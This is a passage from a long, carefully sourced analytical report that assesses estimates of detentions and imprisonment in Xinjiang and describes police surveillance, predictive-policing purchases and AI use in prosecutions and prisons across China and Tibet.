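The claim that China was holding a million Uyghurs became widely known in August 2018, when members of the UN's committee on racial discrimination cited "many credible reports" of it without identifying them, according to ChinaFile's *Where Did the One Million Figure for Detentions in Xinjiang’s Camps* (2019). The committee was more careful in its written conclusions the following month, noting estimates that ranged from tens of thousands to over a million.

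Most of the support for the figure of about a million detainees came from Adrian Zenz, now director of China studies at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in the United States. He used a leaked table of detainee numbers. ChinaFile's *‘Reeducating’ Xinjiang’s Muslims* says the table counted 892,329 people in county-level facilities and left out large cities such as Urumqi, Hotan and Yining. Grose gives the number of counties as 68. In the counties where Uyghurs and other minorities formed the majority, Zenz calculated that the authorities were detaining 12.3 per cent of the minority population. He then assumed a more cautious 10 per cent for the whole region, which came to about a million people. The percentages must refer to adults, since 10 per cent of all 14.9 million non-Han residents would be almost 1.5 million.

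The extrapolation therefore added only about 108,000 people to the leaked total, so the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on the table, whose origin ChinaFile could not confirm. It is also unclear which kinds of detention the table covers. ChinaFile's estimates of a million or more exclude people in ordinary prisons, while Grose describes Zenz's million as people in camps, pre-trial detention centres and prisons together. If ChinaFile is right, the total number of people in custody was well above a million.

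Beijing has called the figure a "groundless lie". It does rely heavily on one leaked table and one researcher, but other evidence gives it some support. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group, reached a similar total in 2018 by interviewing Uyghurs abroad. The Xinjiang Police Files include a closed-door speech that Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, gave on 15 June 2018. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) argues that the speech makes an estimate of between one and two million more plausible. There are also posts by police officers from other provinces who had served in Xinjiang. One wrote that the detention centre in Keriya county held as many as 4,000 people, about four times its capacity in 2017.

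None of this gives an exact number. OHCHR did not confirm any total and concluded only that the camps had held "a substantial proportion" of the region's Muslim minorities. That seems the right level of confidence for the evidence it had. Police records from one county allow a closer check.

### One county, almost person by person

The Xinjiang Police Files contain personal records for nearly all residents of Konasheher, a county in Kashgar prefecture with an official population of 284,134. Zenz counted 22,762 detainees in these records. In *An estimate on the number of children separated from parents*, the Xinjiang Victims Database separately matched the residents' list against other police documents and identified 21,809 people whom the authorities had detained for a prolonged period since January 2017.

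Either total is about 8 per cent of the county's residents, or roughly 12 per cent of its adults. This is very close to the 12.3 per cent that Zenz had calculated from the earlier table for counties of this kind. His total for the county is supported by the database, which identified individuals and came within a thousand of it. The match suggests that the earlier table is genuine, because a forger would have had to guess the detention rate in police files that no outsider had seen.

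Konasheher is not representative of the whole region, because nearly everyone in the county is Uyghur. Documents from other villages and townships show that the authorities detained between 5 and 15 per cent of all residents in Uyghur-majority areas of the south. In central and northern Xinjiang the campaign may have been shorter. If Konasheher's rate applied to all 9.2 million Uyghurs in the four southern prefectures, about 730,000 would have spent time in detention. That figure is consistent with a million detainees across the region, but does not prove it. It is also a total for nearly two years, so fewer people would have been detained on any one day.

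### Counting buildings and counting names

For *China Can Lock Up A Million Muslims In Xinjiang At Once* (2021), reporters at the American news site BuzzFeed News used satellite images to find 347 compounds that looked like camps or prisons and measured their floor area. To estimate how many people the compounds could hold, they used Chinese construction standards issued in 2010 and 2013, which allow between five and seven square metres per person in a cell. By those standards, the compounds had room for 1,014,883 people.

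The similarity between the Zenz and BuzzFeed News estimates is mostly a coincidence, so it does not confirm that China detained a million people. Zenz estimated how many people were in detention in early 2018, while BuzzFeed News estimated how many the detention facilities could hold in April 2021, more than a year after the government said it had emptied the camps.

Capacity can also understate the number of people held. BuzzFeed News counted only compounds that the authorities had built or substantially enlarged since 2016, and left out more than 100 older prisons and detention centres. Early in the campaign, officials also locked people up in converted schools and hospitals. Former detainees from a camp in Mongolküre remembered up to ten people in cells that should have held four at most. Prisons were overcrowded too. Zhao said the authorities would add 57,300 prison places in 2018, but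 in 2017 alone Xinjiang's courts had sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more.

Governments build for the number of prisoners they expect and may then hold fewer, so a capacity figure is best treated as evidence of how many people officials planned to hold.

Counting named detainees avoids these problems but finds far fewer people. According to Grose, the Xinjiang Victims Database lists about 60,000 detainees from 2017 onwards. That figure is a minimum, because people enter the database only if a relative speaks out or a document leaks. The project hopes to reach 100,000 victims (Xinjiang Victims Database, 2026).

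The government has, perhaps unintentionally, helped to show that the entries are reliable. In April 2021 officials announced that they had checked 12,050 people in the database. They said that 1,342 were "fabricated" but confirmed that the other 10,708, about 89 per cent, existed. They said 6,962 of these people were "living a normal life", 3,244 (30 per cent) had criminal convictions, 238 had died and 264 were abroad. Officials released neither the names nor the court decisions, so families could not find out which group a missing relative was in. Leaked lists have sometimes been more useful. AFP reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Database Reveals the Thousands Detained in Xinjiang* that one list helped Nursimangul Abdureshid, a Uyghur in Turkey who had lost contact with her family five years earlier, learn something about where they were.

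### How half a million prosecutions became "1 in 26"

The evidence on prisons is better in that much of it consists of official statistics. In 2016 Xinjiang's courts sentenced 30,595 people, 8,136 of them to five or more years in prison, life imprisonment or death. In 2017 they sentenced 99,326 people, and 86,655 of them, or 87 per cent, received one of these heavier sentences. The region has under 2 per cent of China's population but accounted for 21 per cent of the country's arrests that year.

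Courts handled cases very quickly. The Xinjiang Victims Database describes officials copying evidence from one file to another and courts sentencing people for things they had done decades earlier. In 2017 Ezizgul Memet received a ten-year sentence because, at the age of five or six, she had spent three days of 1976 studying the Quran with her mother. OHCHR reviewed a sample of published judgments, which it warned might not be typical, and found that some courts called an act "extremist" without explaining how it met the legal definition.

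Beijing says these prisoners were convicted of violent terrorism and other crimes. Some certainly were ordinary criminals, but in one township for which the database has detailed records, thieves, murderers and rapists were a tiny minority.

The best-known estimate of the number of prisoners comes from *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* (Carrdus and Irwin, 2024), an article for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. Carrdus and Irwin calculated it from the regional prosecutors' annual reports.

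1. Prosecutors charged 540,826 people between 2017 and 2021 and another 37,819 in 2022, which makes 578,645.
2. Chinese courts convict 99.975 per cent of defendants, which leaves about 578,500.
3. Carrdus and Irwin treated every one of these people as a prisoner who was still inside.
4. They assumed that Han in Xinjiang went to prison at the same rate as people in the rest of China, 80 per 100,000. That gave 8,766 Han prisoners, and they subtracted them to get 569,734.
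5. They divided this by the region's 14.9 million non-Han residents. The result is 3.8 per cent, or one person in 26.

In the headline, "Uyghurs" therefore means all non-Han residents, including Kazakhs and Hui. Carrdus and Irwin assumed that these groups were all imprisoned at the same rate and calculated that one in 17 Uyghur adults was in prison.

The third step is the most doubtful. Even in 2017, the harshest year on record, 12,671 people received sentences of less than five years, and nearly all of them should have been free by the end of 2022. Nobody outside the government knows how long later sentences were, because the court stopped publishing the figures when foreign researchers drew attention to them. Carrdus and Irwin defend this step by citing 19,014 well-documented cases with an average sentence of 8.5 years, and they argue that new prisoners have replaced those released. But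 prosecutors charged about a third as many people in 2022 as they had in an average year over the previous five, and not many more than the courts had sentenced in 2016. Unless prosecutions rose again, new prisoners cannot have replaced everyone who was due for release.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The calculation leaves out people who were already in prison before 2017 and everyone awaiting trial. It may also leave out the courts of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state settler organisation with its own prisons.

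The assumption about Han prisoners looks weak but matters less. The Chinese government says that in many counties minorities make up a smaller share of convicts than of the population, but it has not published the figures for terrorism or state security cases. The table shows the calculation under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Non-Han prisoners | Share of non-Han residents |
|---|---|---|
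| As Carrdus and Irwin calculated it | 569,734 | 1 in 26 |
| Han go to prison at ten times the assumed rate | about 490,800 | 1 in 30 |
| 459,234 people in prison, an estimate from 2025 that Grose cites | about 450,500 | 1 in 33 |
| Non-Han residents make up the same share of prisoners as of the population | about 333,700 | 1 in 45 |

The last row is about as favourable to Beijing's claim about ethnicity as is plausible, and the resulting rate is still twice that of El Salvador, which has the highest known national rate in the world. Leaked local records suggest that even this rate is too low. In three southern townships for which the Xinjiang Victims Database has full records from 2018 or 2019, 4.8 per cent of all residents, or about one in 21, were in prison. The Associated Press found at least one in 25 in Konasheher, counting only people sentenced on terrorism, separatism or extremism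 charges.

### Who is still inside in 2026

Analysts largely agree on how many people were imprisoned, but they disagree about how many have been released. Carrdus and Irwin estimated that there were about 449,000 Uyghur prisoners across the region, and in 2024 they thought the prison population was probably stable or growing. The Xinjiang Victims Database starts from a similar figure of 460,000, which it gets by applying a 5 per cent imprisonment rate to the 9.2 million Uyghurs of southern Xinjiang. It treats all 460,000 as having entered prison in 2017, then subtracts expected releases each year based on the sentence lengths it has documented. This calculation leaves about 377,000 in prison in 2022, about 171,000 at the start of 2026 and about 119,000 at the start of 2027.

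The database rightly presents these as minimum figures, because they exclude northern Xinjiang, other ethnic groups and people sentenced in later years, and assume that prisons release everyone on time. The method is still more convincing than assuming a constant total, because even long sentences end. If both approaches are roughly right about what they measure, the number of political and religious prisoners today is probably in the low hundreds of thousands. That fits what Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026.

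Information about releases is fragmentary. In March 2025 a government website in Kashgar published a list of 20 people who had taken a course for couriers, and the database identified eight of them as former prisoners from Konasheher. Another man, whose sentence was due to end in March 2022, placed a notice in the Aksu Daily about a motorbike he had registered in July 2022. Reports of people being released on time are more common than reports of extended sentences, but there are too few of either to generalise. In one extension, a court gave Ismayil Sidiq, a farmer already serving ten years, another 11 for offences that included praying in secret and refusing to write a "thought report". The database also records 177 people who died after 2017 while serving prison sentences.

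Alison Killing, who has investigated Xinjiang for the Financial Times, says in WBUR's *How China is breaking apart Uyghurs and their culture* (2026) that the camps have mostly closed, but that detention centres and prisons remain open and surveillance has grown. Officials were enlarging some sites while they wound down the camps. Satellite images show that one detention centre near Urumqi grew from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020.

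Killing's investigation, published in May 2026, estimated that Xinjiang could detain about 627,000 people without overcrowding, according to *New Research Exposes China's Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs. That is room for about one resident in 41, the largest detention system in the world relative to population. Capacity was 1.01 million in 2021, but the drop doesn't show how many people were released, since neither figure is a count of prisoners. The remaining places would be enough even for the prison population that Carrdus and Irwin estimated. The Financial Times reported in *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) that human rights researchers believe many facilities are still occupied.

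A former police officer who served in Xinjiang until 2023 told the newspaper that police also held people as a precaution, for anything from a few days to a few weeks, and had quotas for doing so. Nobody prosecutes these detainees and no statistics available to outsiders include them, so if other areas did the same, the number of people who pass through custody each year could be much larger than any estimate of prisoners.

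### Children whose parents were both in detention

Detention also separated children from their parents. Using the family records from Konasheher, the Xinjiang Victims Database found 3,772 children in households where the authorities had detained both parents, or the only parent. That is 4.22 per cent of the county's 89,274 non-Han minors. Among about 600 families with good records, the most common pattern by far was that a court gave the father a long prison sentence in 2017 and officials sent the mother to a camp the next year.

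The project then applied the 4.22 per cent to the estimated number of non-Han children in every county of southern Xinjiang. This gave a total of 143,228, which Human Rights Watch cited in August 2026 as more than 140,000. The count for Konasheher is strong because it comes from named families. The larger figure depends on whether that county was typical of the south, which is likely, given similar detention rates elsewhere, but not proven. It is also unclear where most of these children went. Some lived with grandparents or older siblings and others in state boarding schools, but the database does not show how many ended up in each.

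### How certain each finding is

Well established, because official documents, leaked files and witnesses agree:

- From 2017 to 2019 the authorities held a large share of Xinjiang's Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps without trial, and detainees could not leave.
- Officials sent many people to the camps for lawful behaviour, such as ordinary religious practice or travel.
- Courts handed down far more long prison sentences from 2017, and prosecutors charged more than 578,000 people, including ordinary criminals, between 2017 and 2022.

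Probable, with good evidence but some extrapolation or a limited sample:

- About a million people were in detention at the peak, give or take a few hundred thousand.
- Torture and other ill-treatment were common in the camps and police stations.
- Most of the camps have closed, and well over 100,000 people remain in prison on political or religious grounds.
- More than 100,000 children in southern Xinjiang had both parents, or their only parent, in detention at some point in 2017 or 2018.

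Uncertain, because the necessary records are secret or incomplete:

- How many people passed through the camps in total.
- Whether the share of non-Han residents in prison was ever as high as one in 26, and how far it has fallen since.
- How full the remaining prisons and detention centres are, and how often officials extend sentences.
- How widespread sexual violence was in the camps.

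## Surveillance and predictive policing in the rest of China

Officials in Xinjiang built much of their surveillance system from national programmes that also run in every other province. Researchers have not found another province that locked up a comparable share of its residents, so equipment alone cannot explain the camps. But officials elsewhere already have many of the tools they would need to try something similar, so it matters how well those tools work and how police have used them.

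### The national systems and whom they watch

In 1998 the police began the Golden Shield Project, a programme to move their work onto a national computer network. The project helped turn paper files on ordinary people into records that police can search, though it is best known abroad for internet censorship. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches now run separate databases of residents, fugitives and the "floating population", meaning people who live away from where their household is registered. China Digital Times' *CDT 2025 Year-End Roundup* (2026) reports that the Associated Press investigation that covered Xinjiang's risk scores also found that large American technology companies often knowingly supplied hardware, software and expertise for such systems.

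Local governments next put up police cameras in public places through Safe Cities, which began in 2003, and Skynet, which followed in 2005. In 2015 nine party and government bodies called for a new round, Sharp Eyes, to cover all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. The name recalls Mao Zedong's praise for citizens who spied on one another. According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), Sharp Eyes still relies on rural residents to do some of the watching, and connects village cameras to televisions, smartphones and other devices in their homes. Officials across the country justified the cameras in identical language, warning that easier travel and communication let people "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally".

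Surveillance is more useful to police when they can search cameras and databases together. In 2017 Human Rights Watch described the "police cloud", a set of provincial platforms for pooling police data about citizens. That year, police in Xiangfang, a district of the north-eastern city of Harbin, published a detailed request for such software. It had to analyse a person's phone data, train tickets and hotel stays, map their daily movements and trace their bank transfers. It also had to show who had crossed paths, for example on a flight, in a hotel or at an internet cafe. Xinjiang's IJOP has similar functions, but it also directs officials to visit people at home.

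Police use all of this mainly to follow key individuals, people listed for special watching. A party commission in a city in Gansu province included among them former prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental illness, "key youths" and petitioners, who take complaints to higher authorities. When a camera captures a face, software compares it with the faces on the list and alerts the police if the match is close enough. Police in Luchuan, a county in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted room for five lists with a different alarm for each. A party commission in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold 999 lists, each with its own alarm threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the listed people but causes more false alarms.

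Some people on officials' lists are not suspects. Party officials in one Guangxi district, for example, put former prisoners in the same "service and management" plan as the elderly, veterans, the disabled and women of childbearing age.

### What local police tried to buy

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from purchase notices. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) draws on about 76,000 notices from agencies responsible for monitoring public spaces, published between 2004 and May 2020. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent from 2010 to 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. In 2019 alone, 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment.

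Two years later, *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reported on more than 100,000 bidding documents that ChinaFile had collected and shared with The New York Times. The two studies support each other's interpretation, but they are not independent evidence.

Both found that police planned carefully where to put cameras. In 2019 officials in Xiqiao, a town in the southern province of Guangdong with a mountain popular with tourists, wanted to install 300 facial-recognition cameras. They hoped for a breakthrough in "the difficult problem of how to control people". They chose the sites by listing human needs, such as food, transport, healthcare and entertainment, and the places where people go to meet those needs. A visitor who took the usual route up the mountain would have passed ten cameras, the last next to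 a giant statue of the Buddhist goddess Guanyin.

By 2022 police in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions were also using phone trackers, devices that identify the phones around them. Police in one Guangdong county hoped theirs would detect a Uyghur-Chinese dictionary app, which would suggest that the phone's owner was Uyghur. Police in the city of Zhongshan wanted cameras with microphones that could record voices from at least 300 feet away. At least 25 provinces and regions had built databases of men's DNA. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons almost unchanged, so a sample from one man also helps police identify his male relatives.

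A smaller number of officials wanted software that predicts behaviour. The Harbin request included a module that would learn from past cases of terrorism and violence and then "classify and make predictions about all people". Two counties in Gansu described a system that would give everyone on camera a daily risk score. People would get points, for example, for entering an area for the first time or for entering and not leaving.

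### What the purchases do not prove

Some of the notices were for modest equipment. When Chongxin, a county in Gansu, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists. In Fuzhou, Qian and colleagues found a police plan for a facial-recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn. The front desk manager told them that the hotel's camera could not recognise faces and did not send video to the police.

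The Ministry of Public Security thought that the country's video systems were poor at analysis, and that one of the biggest problems was that nobody had centralised the data. This is not surprising, because more than 8,500 party and government bodies, some with overlapping territory, appear as buyers in about 22,000 awarded contracts. About one buyer in ten was a party organisation, and some of these ran their own cameras. Local governments also signed their contracts separately, so a tracking system could lose somebody who crossed a county line.

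Local offices had their own budgets and priorities, and even in Xinjiang the party could not count on all of them to cooperate with each other. In Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, a planning study complained that other government agencies had failed to see the importance of video surveillance. Police there had few cameras to use besides their own.

Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at ASPI, warned ChinaFile against dismissing all this as chaos, because the programmes run for years or decades, common technical standards are spreading, and a system can be effective without being perfect. A police system that a security researcher found unprotected online in 2026 supports her view. It was a demonstration version made for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, but it held real data. Zheng reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that it recorded the train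 carriage and seat of people arriving from Beijing or Shanghai, photographs from the gates of ski resorts, petrol use, shopping habits and visits to places where people petition the authorities. It also listed almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. One of them found that it had recorded her 78 times at a single intersection.

At least some police data therefore now crosses city and provincial borders. The existence of such a system does not show that police use it every day, and leaving it open to anyone with a web browser suggests limited competence.

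The evidence that prediction works is even weaker. The New York Times called the forecasting technologies "largely unproven" in 2022, and companies bidding for contracts have a reason to exaggerate how accurate their products are. It is hard to show even that facial recognition led to a particular arrest. In February 2020 police detained Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights campaigner who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had stopped using a mobile phone but still went out for meals and exercise. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch could not say whether police had used cameras to find him, and said that proof in such cases was extremely hard to find.

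Two episodes in 2022 are much better documented, because the people affected were numerous and many of them spoke out.

### Red health codes for bank customers in Henan

In 2022 several small rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, blocked customers from withdrawing their savings. After customers began travelling to the province to protest, the health codes on their phones suddenly turned from green to red, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022).

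During the pandemic, people in China had to scan codes with their phones to use taxis and enter restaurants, banks and other public places. A red code marked someone as a health risk. The bank customers said they had followed the local epidemic rules, but red codes kept some from reaching Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and stopped others already there from protesting outside the local banking regulator. Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that more than 1,000 people were affected.

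Customers complained online and to journalists. The city's disciplinary authorities announced an investigation and published the results five days later, on 22 June. Sixth Tone reported that two officials had decided "without authorization" to assign red codes to depositors and had ordered three other people to do it. Those three included the head of stability maintenance at the city's party commission for law enforcement and an employee of the city's Big Data Bureau. The authorities punished all five, and at least one lost their job. *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, a state media account in China Daily, describes what the five did as an abuse of power for reasons unrelated to the epidemic.

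Five people were able to restrict the movements of more than 1,000 because staff at doors and stations all over the city were already turning away anyone with a red health code. They needed only a list of depositors and someone who could change the colour of each person's code. They used no prediction and apparently no AI. To do the same with police officers, the city would have had to find the protesters one by one.

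The punishments show that public anger could still force the authorities to discipline officials, at least when the victims had savings accounts and a grievance that many others shared, a protection nobody in Xinjiang had. But the discipline may not have changed much, because depositors' codes turned red again three weeks later, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Many said their codes went back to green as soon as they called the city's hotline, which led to more speculation about who was changing them.

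### How police traced the protesters of November 2022

In late November 2022 people across China protested against the government's Covid restrictions, and some also criticised the party. Many held up blank sheets of paper. In *The A4 Movement*, Thornton (2023) counts protests in 21 provinces and at more than 200 colleges and universities. Within days, police were phoning people who had taken part.

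Police in several Chinese cities combined phone data, facial recognition and informants to track protesters, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald. One man, identified only as Zhang, wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest in Beijing. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he hid in some bushes and changed his jacket. The police called him the next day and said they knew his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived. Another protester, Wang, had briefly taken off his mask. Two days later, an officer called to tell him that facial recognition had identified him and that there would be "no second chance".

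Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who gave protesters free advice, told AFP that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou seemed to have used "very high-tech methods" to identify them, while police elsewhere relied on camera footage and facial recognition. She thought Beijing police might have taken phone locations from scanners at the scene or from Covid codes that people had scanned nearby (Channels TV, 2022). Lokman Tsui of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab told DW's *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* that police could simply ask the phone company which numbers had connected to a particular mast. This can be imprecise and produce errors, but he thought it would be good enough for intimidating people, as opposed to convicting them in court.

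Protesters' accounts of how police found them mostly rely on what the police told them, and officers have reasons to exaggerate their technology's abilities. The real source might be an informant. Even so, a phone record would explain Zhang's case well, since he had covered his face and lost the men following him.

Most people received only a warning. Police detained organisers and some of the most outspoken participants, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called for the release of everyone held and an end to the harassment of their lawyers and friends. Police used existing technology to identify participants after the protests, which is much easier than predicting who will protest.

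### New software for old cameras

In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, ordered police forces to update their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Experts link the attacks to a mental health crisis that lockdowns and a weak economy had made worse. The existing cameras were mainly useful for finding people already on a police list, which would not have included attackers with no record.

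In May 2026 the Financial Times examined more than a dozen procurement documents and found local authorities across the country adding AI to their camera networks. Hikvision and Huawei, two of China's largest suppliers, sell products that use language models and computer vision, which recognises objects and actions in images. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, the cameras can raise an alarm when they detect a crowd forming, someone entering a closed area, erratic driving or signs that a person on a bridge may be suicidal. Officers can also search recordings by typing a description, such as a woman wearing a red hat.

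The old camera network had ageing hardware, software that did not work well together and too little AI, and it sent footage to central data centres for analysis. Some authorities are keeping their cameras and replacing the servers between them and the data centres with computers that analyse the video locally, a cheaper change that passers-by cannot see. Others are buying new equipment. Yaodu, in Sichuan province, wanted about 175 high-definition cameras with automatic video analysis, and police in Datong asked for cameras that could identify gender, posture and clothing. Early projects are concentrated in crowded city areas and around military and government buildings.

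The budgets for upgrading surveillance equipment are modest. In the 12 tenders that the Financial Times examined, they ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan for a district, according to The Insider. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment, about a decade ago, at around 300 billion yuan. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts issued one tender in that range, the total would be between about 3 billion and 30 billion yuan, or 1 to 10 per cent of the original cost. The authorities can spend so little because they already own the cameras, poles and cables. The small budgets are not reassuring, because a cheap upgrade can spread quickly.

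Searching by text is probably the more important change. A city may have tens of thousands of cameras, and officers can watch only a fraction of the footage. A manager at Hikvision told the newspaper that police no longer had to go through it by hand. He was selling the product, and neither he nor the police have published figures on how often it misses someone or finds the wrong person. But current AI is good at describing clothes, and an officer can check the result in seconds.

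The alarms are hardly predictive, since a camera that detects a crowd is detecting something already happening. The alert may still come early enough for police to break up the crowd, which would be useful against protests. It would do little to stop a man who intends to drive into pedestrians but has so far behaved like everybody else.

### AI in prosecutors' offices, courts and prisons

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an ASPI report with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, describes AI at every stage from arrest to prison. The best documented example is Shanghai's 206 System. In 2017, the party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission told the city to develop the system. The Chinese company iFlyTek built it, and Shanghai launched it in 2019.

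The 206 System combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks evidence, which could protect defendants, but it also assesses how dangerous a suspect is and whether police have grounds for an arrest. Two academics who gained access to the system found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing its accuracy or the data and model behind it.

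Shanghai's prosecutors have also trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in March 2025. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form. In both examples the lenient choice takes extra work, so a tired or cautious prosecutor will often find it easier to agree with the model.

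The effect on verdicts is probably small, because Chinese courts convicted 99.7 per cent of defendants in 2024 and acquitted only 418 people. But prosecutors in Anhui province say a similar system cut the time needed to review a case by 50 to 70 per cent. Software like this would make it easier to repeat a surge in sentencing like Xinjiang's in 2017.

Fujian's prison administration says it is using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments. One prison in Guangzhou uses facial recognition at roll call and sends a psychologist to prisoners whose faces supposedly show anger. Ryan and colleagues conclude that such tools increase existing dangers more than they create new ones, because Chinese courts and prisons were already under party control.

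They also found that the state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which companies have little commercial reason to build well for so few speakers. The stated purpose is to monitor what people say and write in these languages. Censors still rely on human reviewers for minority languages, satire and coded speech, so poor machine translation has given Uyghur writers a small protection that good models would remove.

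### Scoring people's politics, and police who use foreign chatbots

Some Chinese companies are trying to measure political loyalty directly. Researchers at Vanderbilt University uncovered documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet filter. HRIC reports that Geedge was developing AI tools to combine people's internet activity, location and phone records and estimate their "political risk" before they took any public action. These estimates would be a crude version of the list of silent dissenters that Amodei fears.

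Developing such a tool is much easier than making one that works. The company would have few past cases to learn from, just as the police in Xinjiang had few past attackers to learn from. If a person never acts, anyone testing the tool would also struggle to tell whether that person's score was right. Officials might use the scores anyway, since in Xinjiang they sent people to camps on far cruder evidence.

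American AI companies have caught a few Chinese officials, or people who seem to work for them, using their chatbots for this kind of work. OpenAI found the suspected operatives who asked ChatGPT to propose ways to surveil Uyghurs. It also found a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit reports about operations against dissidents and foreign political figures, according to the September 2026 issue of HRIC's *Digital Rights Report*. Anthropic disclosed a larger operation that ran from December 2025 to August 2026, in which suspected Chinese operatives used its Claude models to write files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that is illegal in China.

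In these cases the operatives used AI to write, summarise and sort information about people they had already chosen. The companies see only what happens on their own products, so they cannot say how common this is. Their reports would miss a police officer using a Chinese model on a government computer. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject because it campaigns to keep China behind in AI, although that is not a reason to think it invented the case.

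### What Xinjiang shares with other provinces

The planning study from Shawan allows a comparison between a county in Xinjiang and Xiqiao, which was one of the more advanced users of surveillance in eastern China. Nearly two thirds of Shawan's residents are Han. The figures below come from official plans and purchases, so some of the cameras may not have been installed.

| | Xiqiao, Guangdong | Shawan, Xinjiang |
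|---|---|---|
| Residents | about 300,000 | just over 200,000 |
| Cameras | at least 1,400 | 4,791 |
| Residents per camera | about 210 | about 42 |
| Facial-recognition cameras | 300 | 70 |
| Where these were to go | shops, restaurants, bus stations, cinemas, kindergartens | 50 of the 70 in mosques |

Shawan, in Xinjiang, planned about five times as many cameras per resident as Xiqiao, but Xiqiao had four times as many that could recognise faces. The technology in Xinjiang was no more advanced than elsewhere in China, but officials there used more of it and targeted Islam with it.

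Much of the rest was standard across China. Shawan's planners cited the same 2015 national policy as officials elsewhere. Like authorities in Beijing, Shandong, Fujian and two other provinces, they wanted a platform to feed video from hotels, petrol stations and shops to the police. A county in Guangxi wanted traffic cameras that could save a picture of the driver separately from the car, and Xinjiang's police used similar technology to find drivers who were not the registered owners. Some technology also spread from Xinjiang. A contractor built the first region-wide database of iris scans there around 2017, with room for 30 million people, and later won contracts for large databases elsewhere in China.

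*Monitoring the Frontier*, a report by Kondi (2026) for the Washington research group C4ADS, found the same pattern of suppliers in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. China's three big telecommunications companies are among the main distributors, and much of the equipment comes from manufacturers under American sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview.

*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) says that the C4ADS report draws on more than 300,000 procurement records. Not all of these are surveillance contracts. C4ADS searched with 165 Chinese terms and flagged only records containing at least two of them. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that this produced 368 contracts in Xinjiang and that police were the named buyer in 55 of them (about 15 per cent). The true number is certainly higher, because the government does not publish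 its most sensitive contracts. For the same reason, C4ADS cautions that comparisons between regions are only indicative.

The main difference between Xinjiang and other provinces is whom the police watch. In most provinces they concentrate on key individuals, outsiders and suspected criminals, and a Han resident with no record can go for years without noticing the system. In Xinjiang the authorities treated every member of certain ethnic groups as a possible threat, and used checkpoints, visits by officials and detention camps against them. ChinaFile suggested that Xinjiang may not be a preview of the rest of China, because the government has not decided that any other population needs such close attention. If so, other provinces' protection from similar treatment depends mainly on the leadership's opinion of the people who live there.

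Uyghurs lack that protection even outside Xinjiang. Police in Beijing and Guangxi asked for cameras that could detect whether a person was Uyghur, and one county in Fujian wanted to monitor the places where Uyghurs lived.

### Tibet, the closest case

Tibet is the only other region where the authorities have treated most of the population in a similar way. Chen Quanguo's convenience police stations came from there, and Kondi calls Tibet the "prototype" and Xinjiang the "scale-up". ChinaFile found no checkpoints like Xinjiang's elsewhere in China, but Tibet seems to be an exception. International Campaign for Tibet's *Long march to perfecting the state of surveillance in China* (2020) reports large numbers of checkpoints and police stations there. That is an advocacy group's account, but Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024) also describes checkpoints in Tibet, where police copy the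 contents of phones with the same kind of device they use in Xinjiang.

In a study with the London organisation Tibet Watch, the research group Turquoise Roof examined an app called National Anti-Fraud Centre. The group's account of compulsory installation rests on the testimony of a refugee from Golog, a Tibetan area of Qinghai province. The researchers ran the Android and Windows versions and concluded that the data the app collects could be useful for much more than fighting fraud. This does not show that police have used the app to find dissidents, and it is weaker evidence than the leaked search records for Jingwang Weishi in Urumqi.

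The researchers also used procurement notices to identify a police platform in the Tibet Autonomous Region that combines several older police databases using software from the American company Oracle. Officially, it is for fighting organised crime. According to Turquoise Roof, the campaign it serves also treats moderate religious and cultural expression, social work and calls for the right to use the Tibetan language as crimes.

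Tibetans live with checkpoints, neighbourhood police stations, phone searches and a central police database, all of which Uyghurs faced in 2017. But researchers have not documented mass detention in Tibet on anything like the scale of Xinjiang's camps.

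## What the social credit system is, and why there is no national score

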